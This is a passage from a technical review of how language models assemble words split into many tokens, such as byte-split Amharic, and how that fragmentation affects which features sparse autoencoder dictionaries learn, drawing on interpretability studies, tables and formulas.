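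The middle fragments help to limit this burden by acting as relays. When the researchers overwrote the vectors at middle positions with vectors from the failed run, canonicity at the last position dropped, even though the overwritten fragments were the same in both words. The loss must therefore come from information about the first fragment that the middle positions had picked up and passed on. Each position does this over two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it. Overwriting all the middle positions at once reduced canonicity by at most 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In longer words, overwriting them together caused about one and a half times the sum of the losses from overwriting each separately, so the relays can partly compensate when one of them is overwritten.

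They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, but at very different depths. This table gives the layer at which 80% of the gap closes for six of the models:

| Model | Position encoding | Total layers | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
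| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Position encoding tells a model where each token is in the text. Rotary encoding and ALiBi give attention the distance between two tokens directly. Learned encoding assigns a separate vector to each position, so the model has to work out the distance. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this extra step explains why some models are slower, though they haven't tested this. Size, tokenizer and training data don't separate the fast models from the slow ones. Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all use rotary encoding, so the fast models are the better guide to how they behave.

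These figures mark the layer at which a vector contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish assembling the word, which is earlier than the layer at which the word is readable. In Llama 2-7B, a two-token word passes the 80% mark at layer 2, while Patchscopes works best on vectors from layers 5 to 7. A dictionary trained on layer 2 would therefore learn from vectors that contain the parts of many words before the model has combined them.

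At the 80% depth, though, the vector already indicates whether assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average vector of failed splits from the average vector of successful ones, then scored new splits along the resulting direction. In Llama 2-7B, a randomly chosen successful split scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time in Wikipedia sentences. Users of a dictionary could run a similar check to find which last fragments are worth searching. But fitting the direction requires words that also exist as single tokens, and a heavily split language has few of them.

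The same requirement limits the whole study. All the words are English and have a single-token form, so they exclude the rare words, names and technical terms that a tokenizer always splits. It is unclear which way this biases the results. The word *poor* appears as one token many times in training, so the model has a well-developed vector for the fragments to move towards. It has no such vector for ባቡር if the tokenizer always breaks the word into bytes. However, *po* followed by *or* rarely appears in training as a spelling of *poor*, whereas ባቡር is split the same way whenever the surrounding text is similar, so the model could learn that sequence as a unit.

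Words without a single-token form may be harder to recover from a model's layers. Kaplan and colleagues recovered 93.2% of artificially split words from at least one layer, and 77.4% of words that the tokenizer really does split. However, they tested the two groups differently, comparing the artificially split words with the model's token vectors and using Patchscopes for the others.

Canonicity may also miss some successes, because a model could represent a split word differently from the intact word and still use it correctly. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their measure would count this as a partial failure. A dictionary that learned the word's feature from the intact form might also fail to detect it in the split form.

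### Partial words, and languages other than English

Mehta and colleagues extended the Patchscopes test to 14 languages, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as their main model. Their criterion for a word $w$ with fragments $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is generous:

$$S_w = \bigvee_{i=1}^{n} \bigvee_{l=1}^{L} \text{Match}\left(y^{\,l}_{t_i},\, w\right)$$

Here $y^{\,l}_{t_i}$ is the model's output when given the vector from fragment $t_i$ at layer $l$. The word passes if this output begins with $w$ for at least one fragment at any of the $L$ layers, so a pass may mean that the whole word is readable at only one layer.

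They also applied the test to parts of words and found that models build up a word through its prefixes. Qwen3's tokenizer splits the name *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*. The model could decode "Lay" at the position of *ay* in the first layer, and "Layla" at the position of *la* by the fifth. They call this subword detokenization and use it in FragMend, their method for adding vocabulary. The pattern also appears in Gujarati, a language of western India that needs 6.8 times as many tokens as English with this tokenizer.

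This fits the relays that Busigin and Pinter found, because in both cases the middle fragments accumulate information about the ones before them. It also means that an earlier fragment can hold more meaningful information than its own few letters or bytes. That information can be misleading, though. The prefix of *Layla* is also the English verb *lay*, and a feature for that verb could plausibly fire on the name.

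The Gujarati result shows that heavy splitting doesn't rule out assembly. Mehta and colleagues used decoded vectors as starting points for new vocabulary entries, but these worked poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic. They suspect that the activation vectors are weaker because the model had little training in those languages. Qwen3 uses 4.1 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, fewer than for Gujarati, so the number of fragments can't fully explain the poor results. The quality of a new vocabulary entry is only indirect evidence of how well the model assembled the word.

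A failed Patchscopes test doesn't always mean the model failed to assemble the word. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally yielded more usable vocabulary entries, but the 4B model yielded fewer than this trend would predict. In a sample of its outputs, Mehta and colleagues found that it often produced reasoning text or stray instructions instead of repeating the word. This happened at one or more layers for nearly half of the sampled Gujarati words and 30% of the Odia words, but never with the 2B model. The 4B model may well have assembled some of these words but failed to follow the prompt.

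Most of the evidence from other languages is about Arabic, which is well-resourced. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that early layers rejoin split words in Arabic too.

### English one letter at a time

The closest English counterpart to text split into bytes is text split into letters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models science and common-sense questions one character at a time, with no markers between words. They then checked whether the usual tokens reappeared inside the model. For each position and layer, they listed the five vocabulary tokens whose vectors best matched the activation vector. The recovery score at layer $\ell$ is

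$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens the text would normally have and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the set of tokens listed at any position. The ranges below cover four benchmarks:

| Model | Highest recovery score | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 |
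| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 |

All three models recover at least half of the tokens. Llama recovers more than Qwen on every benchmark yet loses far more accuracy, so the highest recovery score is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. Recovery in the early layers seems to matter more. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recover more tokens in those layers and lose less accuracy. On the easiest benchmark, Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3 points with 7 billion. Yang and colleagues found no single feature of the models' design that explains the differences between families.

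To check that the models use the recovered words, they removed each word's direction $w_t$ from the activation vectors $h_j$ at the positions of its letters:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j - \langle h_j, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

Accuracy dropped sharply when the recovered tokens were removed from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when removal started late. Llama had recovered only about a quarter of its tokens in the early layers, yet removing those caused most of the drop in accuracy. It recovered most of the others later, when they had little effect on its answers. A word that is readable in a late layer may therefore have little to do with how the model processed the text.

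The models relied on attention between the letters of a word, as models do with ordinary fragments. When Yang and colleagues blocked this attention in the first five layers, recovery fell in every model. Longer tokens were generally harder to recover. Qwen's score fell from 0.86 for tokens of two characters to 0.39 for those of five or more. Words split into eight or ten bytes may therefore be hard to recover too, but Yang and colleagues did not test byte-level or multilingual text. Every token they looked for was also already in the vocabulary, an advantage that a model reading Amharic bytes often lacks.

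### Late, partial and failed assembly

None of these studies tracked an Amharic word byte by byte, so this account of how a model processes ባቡር ("train") when it is split into nine single-byte tokens is an inference. The third byte completes ባ, the sixth completes ባቡ, and the ninth completes the word. If the model builds prefixes here as it does in Gujarati, it may represent one syllable at the third position, two at the sixth, and parts of a character at the positions in between.

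If the model does assemble the word, the fragments may become hard to find in later layers. Busigin and Pinter cite Feucht and colleagues (2024), who found that in the early layers, the last position of a multi-token word loses information about the preceding tokens. A dictionary trained on a later layer would then find the word at its ninth and last byte, with only traces of the other eight.

When a model assembles a word late, the result appears at the same position but in a deeper layer. A dictionary for an earlier layer would find bytes and prefixes at all nine positions. In Llama 2-7B, one extra fragment beyond the third delays the assembly of an English word by less than a layer, which suggests that assembling nine tokens doesn't require a very deep layer. But BLOOM takes 17 of its 30 layers to assemble English words of just four fragments, so other models may assemble words much later.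 Late assembly also leaves fewer layers to search, because words become harder to decode again as the model shifts to predicting the next token. Dictionaries for every layer, such as Google's set for Gemma 3, at least let researchers look for the right depth.

If the model only partly assembles the word, the ninth position contains some of the word's direction mixed with the identity of the final byte. For example, the model might have combined ቡ and ር but carried over too little from ባ. A feature for "train" would then respond weakly, or a feature for another word with the same ending might respond instead. The sixth position could still hold a clear representation of ባቡ, which would make the prefix easier to find than the word.

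When assembly fails, the ninth position encodes little more than the last byte and the model's prediction of what follows. The English failures suggest that this can be misleading. After *advance* and *d*, the model behaved as though a word beginning with *d* had just started, so features for such words could fire in the middle of a sentence about advanced technology. The model can misread a byte in even more ways when that byte occurs in many characters.

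The model may still gather the meaning after the word has ended. Gong and colleagues split 500 English words into fragments, such as *air* + *port*, and prompted the model to remember each concept. They then read the activation vectors from an unrelated sentence that followed, about the capital of France. They could identify the original word among the 500 from these vectors at least 98% of the time in all five models tested. The effect may be much weaker in ordinary text, which doesn't instruct the model to remember a word. Even so, searching only the nine positions of ባቡር could miss a meaning that the model represents a few tokens later.

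## How fragmentation reduces the training examples for a concept

A dictionary trained on a fixed number of activation vectors gets fewer words from a heavily split language, and therefore fewer examples of each concept. A rough estimate of this reduction assumes, for simplicity, that the model assembles every word from its fragments and that the meaning is present only at the last fragment.

### Counting the examples

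Suppose a dictionary trains on $N$ activation vectors and a share $q$ of them come from one language. If the tokenizer has a fertility of $F$ in that language, those $Nq$ vectors cover $Nq/F$ words. A concept that occurs $r$ times per word is then present at about

$$n \approx \frac{N q r}{F}$$

positions.

Take a billion vectors, one in a thousand of them from the language, and a concept that occurs once in 10,000 words. At a fertility of 1.3, about that of English, the dictionary gets 77 examples of the concept. At a fertility of 8 it gets 12.5. (OpenAI's tokenizers split Amharic about this finely.)

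Developers may instead start from a fixed amount of text. A million words contain the concept 100 times however the tokenizer splits them. The language's share of the vectors, $q$, grows in proportion to $F$, so the two cancel out.

| What is fixed | Fertility | Positions | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 1.3 | 1,000,000 | 769,000 | 77 |
| Vectors | 8 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 12.5 |
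| Text | 1.3 | 1,300,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Text | 8 | 8,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The first two rows apply to a developer who gives every language the same token budget. The last two are closer to what happens when a developer runs a ready-made mix of documents through the model. In both cases, the concept occupies one in 13,000 of the language's positions at the lower fertility and one in 80,000 at the higher.

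Splitting reduces the number of examples less than the language's small share of the data does. If English makes up 90% of the billion vectors, an equally common English concept gets about 69,000 examples. The small share accounts for a factor of 900 in that gap, and the difference in fertility accounts for a factor of about six.

### Why frequent fragments come first

Even with 100 examples guaranteed, the extra positions matter because of what else the dictionary could learn from them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocation. The data contain many patterns, pattern $i$ occurs at a share $p_i$ of positions, and the dictionary has a limited number of features to divide among them. If it gives $m_i$ features to pattern $i$, the expected loss is

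$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(m_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss from that pattern each time it occurs. In the simplest case a pattern is either absent or present at a fixed strength. With no feature it costs 1 per occurrence, and with one feature it costs only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Adding the feature therefore lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best dictionary of a given size covers the most frequent patterns and none of the others.

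A feature's value is roughly the number of times it fires multiplied by the error it removes each time. Suppose one fragment fills 2% of the 8 million positions in the table's last row. A feature for that fragment fires 160,000 times, while a feature for the concept fires 100 times. If each firing removes the same amount of error, the fragment feature is 1,600 times as valuable. A single byte can fill much more than 2% of positions. The byte E1 begins every basic Amharic letter, so it would fill close to a third of the positions in text split entirely into bytes.

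This determines which feature has priority, but a large enough dictionary can learn both. Features for all 256 possible bytes would take up less than half a percent of a dictionary with 65,536 entries. The concept is more likely to be left out if the dictionary also learns features for partial characters, prefixes and bytes in particular contexts, because there are far more of these than single bytes.

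Michaud and colleagues describe another way common patterns can use up a dictionary's features. Some patterns vary continuously, like points on a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by adding more narrow features to cover such a pattern. In one simulation with a single very common pattern of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features discovered only 3 million patterns. It is unclear whether real dictionaries do this. When the researchers also let the pattern's strength vary, which they consider more realistic, their toy dictionaries stopped adding features for it after about two per dimension.

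### Where the assumptions fail

Let $a$ be the average number of positions that hold the concept each time it occurs. The count becomes

$$n \approx \frac{N q r a}{F}$$

and the calculation so far has set $a$ to 1. Failed assembly lowers it, and a meaning that persists after the word raises it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that fire on a country's name and also on descriptions of the country. If all of a word's fragments carried its meaning, $a$ would equal $F$ and the dilution would disappear. But a concept that lingers for several words in English may do so in Amharic as well, in which case the gap between the languages remains.

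The rate $r$ also differs between languages because some put more meaning into each word. The token ratio is therefore a better guide than fertility for comparing the loss of examples across languages.

Equal gain per firing is the least realistic assumption. At the last fragment of a well-assembled word, the word's meaning may make up much more of the activation vector than the byte's identity does. Because the reconstruction error is a squared distance, the concept's direction needs to be only 40 times as strong in the vector to match a fragment that fires 1,600 times as often. That strength is still hard to reach, especially in early layers, where the vector mostly represents the fragment.

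Examples from other languages could matter more than the number lost to fragmentation. Templeton and colleagues report that many of their features respond to the same concept in several languages. If the model represents ባቡር and *train* with the same direction, the dictionary can learn the feature from 69,000 English examples, and adding or losing a dozen Amharic ones makes no difference. Fragmentation then matters for concepts that English text rarely mentions, such as a local institution, and for concepts that the model represents with a separate direction in each language.

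### How often a concept must occur

Templeton and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of how common a concept has to be for a dictionary to learn a feature for it. They trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it, then had the model describe the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. A human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers then compared the results with how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the training text.

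A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the dictionary's number of alive features. The three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive features, after excluding the 2%, 35% and 65% of features that were dead. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion alive features.

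Applied to the dilution formula, with $M$ alive features, the condition is roughly

$$\frac{q r}{F} \gtrsim \frac{1}{M}$$

If the number of vectors is fixed, the example concept occurs once in 13 million tokens at a fertility of 1.3, which is near the limit for the largest of the three dictionaries. At a fertility of 8, it occurs once in 80 million tokens, and learning it would require a dictionary nearly seven times as large. The largest dictionaries in Google's set for Gemma 3 have about a million features. One of these could learn the concept from this language alone only if the language supplied about 1.3% of the vectors at a fertility of 1.3, or 8% at a fertility of 8.

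When the amount of text is fixed, the threshold barely changes, because the concept still occurs 100 times in about a billion tokens regardless of fertility. Splitting then hinders feature discovery through competition from fragments, which this threshold does not measure separately.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the original result, which covers single-word concepts in one model. The researchers counted names by searching for them between spaces, so their counts don't distinguish the metal lead from the verb. They trained their dictionaries on text similar to the model's training text, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' text or in the model's text mattered. This uncertainty is serious for a low-resource language, because the model itself may have learned the concept poorly. They also note that a concept without its own feature can still appear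 as a combination of others, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

Later work has mostly tested the idea on artificial data, where the true directions are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred thousands of times as often as others. Their dictionaries had 3,200 features, enough for every direction. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a nested design called Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were the most frequent ones.

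In the allocation model, a dictionary with enough capacity for every pattern learns them all, so rare patterns are evidently lost before capacity runs out. Even the rarest directions in this experiment occurred about three times per million samples, roughly 40 times as often as the example concept at a fertility of 1.3 and 250 times as often as at a fertility of 8.

Rarity was only part of the problem. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three. Because BatchTopK failed so badly on common directions, we can't learn much from it about how many examples a rare one needs.

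Real dictionaries probably have less room than that. In *SynthSAEBench*, a set of artificial tests for dictionaries, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recommend training 4,096 features on data with 16,384 true directions. They argue that language models always contain more concepts than a dictionary has features. This shortage can cause training to mix several directions into one feature. A rare concept may then become a minor part of a feature for something more common, and a search for its own feature would miss it. The best design in their tests scored about 0.88 at detecting directions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent directions, so the data contained enough information to detect at least those directions.

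How much data a dictionary needs in total is a related matter. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder both matched it to the same feature in the larger run, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 each time. For Gemma 2 2B the shares were:

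| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Standard (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed vectors almost as well as those trained on 500 million. A dictionary that reconstructs Amharic vectors well may therefore have learned few stable Amharic features. In the worked example, the language supplies only a million vectors, fewer than the smallest of these runs used, and it shares the dictionary with every other language.

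It is hard to say what a good score is, because dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and reports that this consistency depends on how frequent a feature is, in both artificial and real data. That fits the rest of the evidence, but none of these experiments varied how finely a tokenizer splits a language.

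### Features that never train

A feature can also fail because training doesn't adjust it. In the standard design, a dead feature gets no gradient, the signal training uses to adjust features, so it stays dead.

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that overlap between directions is a more basic cause of dead features than too few examples. In artificial data with unrelated directions, every design they tried worked reasonably well. When they gave the directions a large shared component, TopK lost more than 95% of its features at typical sparsity levels, and their own design still lost about 41%. Activation vectors from text split into a small set of bytes might overlap in a similar way, since they have so much in common, but the experiment didn't use text.

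A working feature can also be mistaken for a dead one if it rarely fires. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A sample of that size contains the example concept 0.77 times on average at a fertility of 1.3, and 0.125 times at a fertility of 8. If occurrences were independent, a perfect feature for the concept would be counted as dead 46% of the time at the lower fertility and 88% of the time at the higher. Methods that revive inactive features could then retrain a good feature to do something else.

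Rare features are learned more slowly partly because of the training method. Ordinary gradient descent averages the update to a feature's direction over all positions, and positions where the feature is off contribute nothing. A feature that fires a tenth as often is therefore learned about a tenth as fast. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) use a different update. For rare features, it amounts to dividing the ordinary update by roughly how often each feature is expected to fire. They prove that rare and common features are then learned at the same local rate.

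On Gemma 2 2B, their dictionary matched Google's at identifying concepts from single features after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Google's. The comparison did not test rare concepts separately, and the two designs also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that Templeton and colleagues' threshold depends on the training method. Even with a faster update, 12 sentences may be too few to separate a concept from whatever else they have in common.

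### A shorter stretch of text

Fragmentation also reduces the number of words in each example. To collect activation vectors, researchers run the model on windows of a fixed number of tokens. Ghosh and colleagues used 1,024-token windows for Gemma 2 2B, which hold about 788 words at a fertility of 1.3 tokens per word and 128 at a fertility of 8. The 512-token windows that Korznikov and colleagues used hold about 394 and 64 words at those fertilities.

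A model can't use text outside the window. If the opening of a contract names the goods and a clause 300 words later refers to "the items", a window of English text can include both. At a fertility of 8, the same number of tokens covers too few words to include both, so the vector at "the items" will lack the connection even if the model would have made it with the full passage. Fragmentation is therefore likely to affect concepts that depend on a long passage more than the meanings of single words.

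Making the window six times as long lets it hold as many words as before, but may not fully restore the model's ability to predict what comes next. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) proves this limit for artificial sequences in which only a fixed number of earlier symbols matter. Suppose four symbols are written as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the model sees only the last three bits, 101. The next bit could complete a symbol that began with the final 1 or start a new symbol, and the model can't tell which from the window.

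UTF-8 mostly avoids this confusion because the first byte of a character never has the same value as a later one. The second and third bytes can match, as in ለ (*le*), which is E1 88 88, but the model needs to look back only to the E1 to tell them apart. More practically, Fesharaki and colleagues find that the guarantee for a given window size depends on the windows that cover the least text, which the average token length can hide. A window that averages 128 words will cover fewer in passages full of names and technical terms, which tokenizers tend to split most.

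## Which features a dictionary learns from fragmented text

The dictionary may not learn one clean feature for a concept even when the text supplies enough examples of it, if the language's words are heavily split. It may learn several features that each cover some uses of the word for that concept, or only features for the word's fragments. These outcomes are easy to confuse because in each case some feature fires reliably on the word.

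The studies closest to this question cover English, Arabic in a very small model, and languages such as Hindi and Bulgarian. None directly examined a low-resource language that the tokenizer splits heavily, so conclusions about a language like Amharic are inferences.

### Telling the outcomes apart

If the tokenizer splits the Amharic word ባቡር ("train") into single bytes, the model receives nine tokens. The dictionary could then end up with any of these:

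| Outcome | What fires on ባቡር | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One concept feature | A single feature at the last byte | It stays off in other words that end in the same byte, and fires on other ways of mentioning a train |
| Divided concept | Different features at the last byte, depending on the word's form or context | Together they detect trains much better than the best one does alone |
| Partial information | Features at several positions, each shared with many other words | A classifier that reads all nine positions detects trains, but one that reads a single position doesn't |
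| Fragment, character or script features | Features for bytes, letters or the Ge'ez script | They fire just as strongly in unrelated words |

The last byte of ባቡር is AD in hexadecimal, which also completes the common letters ክ (*k*) and ይ (*y*). A feature that fires on AD in all three letters is a fragment feature, whatever its label. If it fires only when AD completes ባቡር, it responds to the whole word, though it may still track the spelling and not the meaning. Testing it on the English word *train*, or on an Amharic description of a train, would help to settle that. (A feature can fail the English test and still mark the meaning, since the model may represent the concept separately in each language.)

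A standard dictionary handles each position separately, so the hardest case for it is a word whose information is split across positions. Suppose the model represents ባ at the third byte, ቡ at the sixth and ር at the ninth, but never combines them. The dictionary can learn a feature for each letter, but none of them means "train". More features or more training data wouldn't help, because no single vector contains the whole word. A researcher could search for the three letter features firing in sequence, but only after deciding to look for that word.

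### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for "math", for example, may split into features for "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this and a less visible problem they named feature absorption. They gave Gemma 2 2B single-token English words and searched Google's dictionaries for features that mark a word's first letter. One dictionary had separate features for lowercase and uppercase L. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, since both features are easy to find.

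In absorption, a general feature fails to fire in some cases where it should, and a more specific feature fires instead. One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of a feature's firings that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and 1 is perfect). However, it did not fire on the word *short*, where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that information. When Chanin and colleagues switched the "short" feature off, the model became much less able to name the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

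The sparsity penalty causes this absorption. Chanin and colleagues built artificial vectors from four known directions and trained a dictionary with four features. When the directions occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that direction 1 occurred only with direction 0. The dictionary learned one feature that fires for direction 0 except when direction 1 is present, and another for the sum of the two. Reconstruction was still perfect, and when both directions were present the dictionary needed one active feature instead of two. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, and found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity at best reduced absorption.

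All the words in that experiment were single English tokens. Words split into fragments could make the problem worse in languages where nouns change their endings. Take the Georgian noun for "house", and suppose that a tokenizer splits it into bytes. Five of its case forms end in five different bytes:

| Case | Form | Romanized | Last byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | სახლი | *sakhli* | 98 |
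| Ergative | სახლმა | *sakhlma* | 90 |
| Dative | სახლს | *sakhls* | A1 |
| Instrumental | სახლით | *sakhlit* | 97 |
| Adverbial | სახლად | *sakhlad* | 93 |

Suppose also that the model assembles the word perfectly, so that the activation vector at the last byte of form $i$ is

$$h_i = c + e_i$$

where $c$ is the direction for "house" and $e_i$ is the direction for the ending. For simplicity, let all these directions have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. The dictionary can represent $h_i$ with a "house" feature and an ending feature, each with an activation of 1. With an L1 penalty, the cost is $2\lambda$. Or it can use one feature that points along $c + e_i$, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, at a cost of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, so the penalty favours a separate "house" feature for each case.

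Learning each case form of "house" separately takes five features instead of one, and a dictionary with limited capacity may not have room for them. It would then do better with one "house" feature, or with none if the noun is rare, since the ending features are useful for every other noun too. Separate features also have fewer training examples each. If the dictionary gets 12.5 examples of "house", as in the earlier estimate for a fertility of 8, each case form has 2.5 on average. English has a milder form of the same problem because most nouns have only a singular and a plural.

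The dictionary might instead learn a general "house" feature that works for four of the forms and a separate feature for the nominative. A researcher who tested the general feature only on those four forms would have no reason to suspect that it misses the nominative.

Chanin and colleagues look for split concepts using a classifier limited to $k$ features, and they increase $k$ by one at a time. A large jump in F1 suggests that the added feature covers another part of the concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) applies the same test and counts an F1 increase of more than 0.03 as splitting. It also requires an F1 above 0.4 before treating a feature as representing a first letter.

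If the Georgian noun's five forms are equally common and each has its own perfect feature, the classifier's F1 is 0.33 with one feature, then 0.57, 0.75, 0.89 and finally 1 with all five. Because the best single feature falls below the 0.4 threshold, someone searching for one "house" feature would conclude that the dictionary had missed the concept, even though five features together detect it perfectly. The features' directions would hint that they are related, because any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which comes entirely from the shared direction $c$.

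### Features tied to a few tokens

Researchers can also measure how strongly a feature depends on particular tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used a token concentration score. If $A_i(v)$ is the total activation of feature $i$ over all occurrences of token $v$, the score is

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{top 30}} A_i(v)}{\sum_{v} A_i(v)}$$

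where the top 30 are the tokens with the highest average activation for that feature. A score of 0.5 means that 30 tokens account for half of everything the feature does.

They applied it to English text, in which tokenizers split few words. For each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best distinguished written-out reasoning from ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 30–52% of the features selected with difficult mathematics problems had a score above 0.5, compared with 63–78% of those selected with general questions. In one of the models, where they scored every layer, concentration was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones.

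A high score doesn't prove that the tokens cause the feature to fire, so Ma and colleagues also inserted a few of each feature's top tokens into text with no reasoning in it. This significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features. They then had another language model look for counterexamples to the features that had passed. It found counterexamples for all 248 features they checked, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but didn't activate the feature. Many of these "reasoning" features apparently responded to the words and phrases that people use when they reason.

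Ma and colleagues offer a reason why sparse dictionaries favour such cues, apart from how often the cues occur. They model an activation vector as

$$h = a\,v + b\,g$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction for a cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is the rest of the reasoning, which varies randomly over $m$ other directions. With an L1 penalty, the cue's activation falls only from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part is spread so thinly that most of its components fall below the level at which the penalty sets them to zero. If $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $m = 400$, the dictionary keeps 81% of the cue's squared length and at most about 5% of the varied part's. This happens even though the dictionary contains all the right directions.

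The last byte of a split word is a stable cue of this kind because it is the same every time. The argument wouldn't apply if the model always represents the word's meaning along one direction, because the meaning would then be just as stable. It would apply if the meaning varies with context, or if the model assembles the word differently from one sentence to the next. No one has measured how often either happens in a heavily split language.

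Token concentration would be a poor measure of features in such a language. If a tokenizer splits Amharic into single bytes, the basic letters use only 65 different tokens in total, so almost any feature would get a high score. A perfect "train" feature that fires only at the end of ባቡር would score 1, because the token is AD every time it fires, but so would a feature for the byte AD. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how often each feature fires when AD occurs, which is nearly always for the byte feature and very rarely for the "train" feature.

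### Characters and scripts

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported a case of split characters in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the earliest studies of sparse dictionaries. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on a one-layer model, and one feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly.

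The tokenizer split many Arabic characters into two bytes. For example, ث (*th*) became D8 and AB. The main Arabic feature typically fired only on the second byte, while a different feature fired on the first. A third feature fired on the prefix *al-* ("the"), where the main one did not. The dictionary therefore divided Arabic script partly by each byte's position within its character.

This division makes sense for a model that predicts the next token. The main feature raised the probability of D8 and D9, the bytes that begin most Arabic letters. These bytes are likely to follow the second byte of a character but not the first. Such a feature is useful to the model, and real in that sense, but it is unrelated to what an Arabic word means.

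Bricken and colleagues chose features because they were easy to check, and a one-layer model has little capacity to assemble words. The result is good evidence that dictionaries can learn character features, but it doesn't show whether a larger model's dictionary would also learn word features.

More recent work finds a strong dependence on script in larger models. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, studied features that fire much more in some languages than in others. They converted sentences from languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters, then checked whether the same features still stood out. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of features:

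$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity between the original and the romanized text was typically below 0.3, and between romanized text and English it was close to zero. Two sets of 100 features with a similarity of 0.3 still have about 46 in common. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity stayed low in every layer. The pattern also held in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which translated romanized text fairly well, so a failure to understand the text can't easily explain it.

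Verma and colleagues romanized Hindi text in two ways, once with diacritics and once in plain letters, and the two versions had largely separate sets of features. Both versions use the Latin script, so a difference in script can't explain the separation. The diacritics change how the tokenizer splits words, so fragment features are a plausible explanation, but Verma and colleagues didn't test it.

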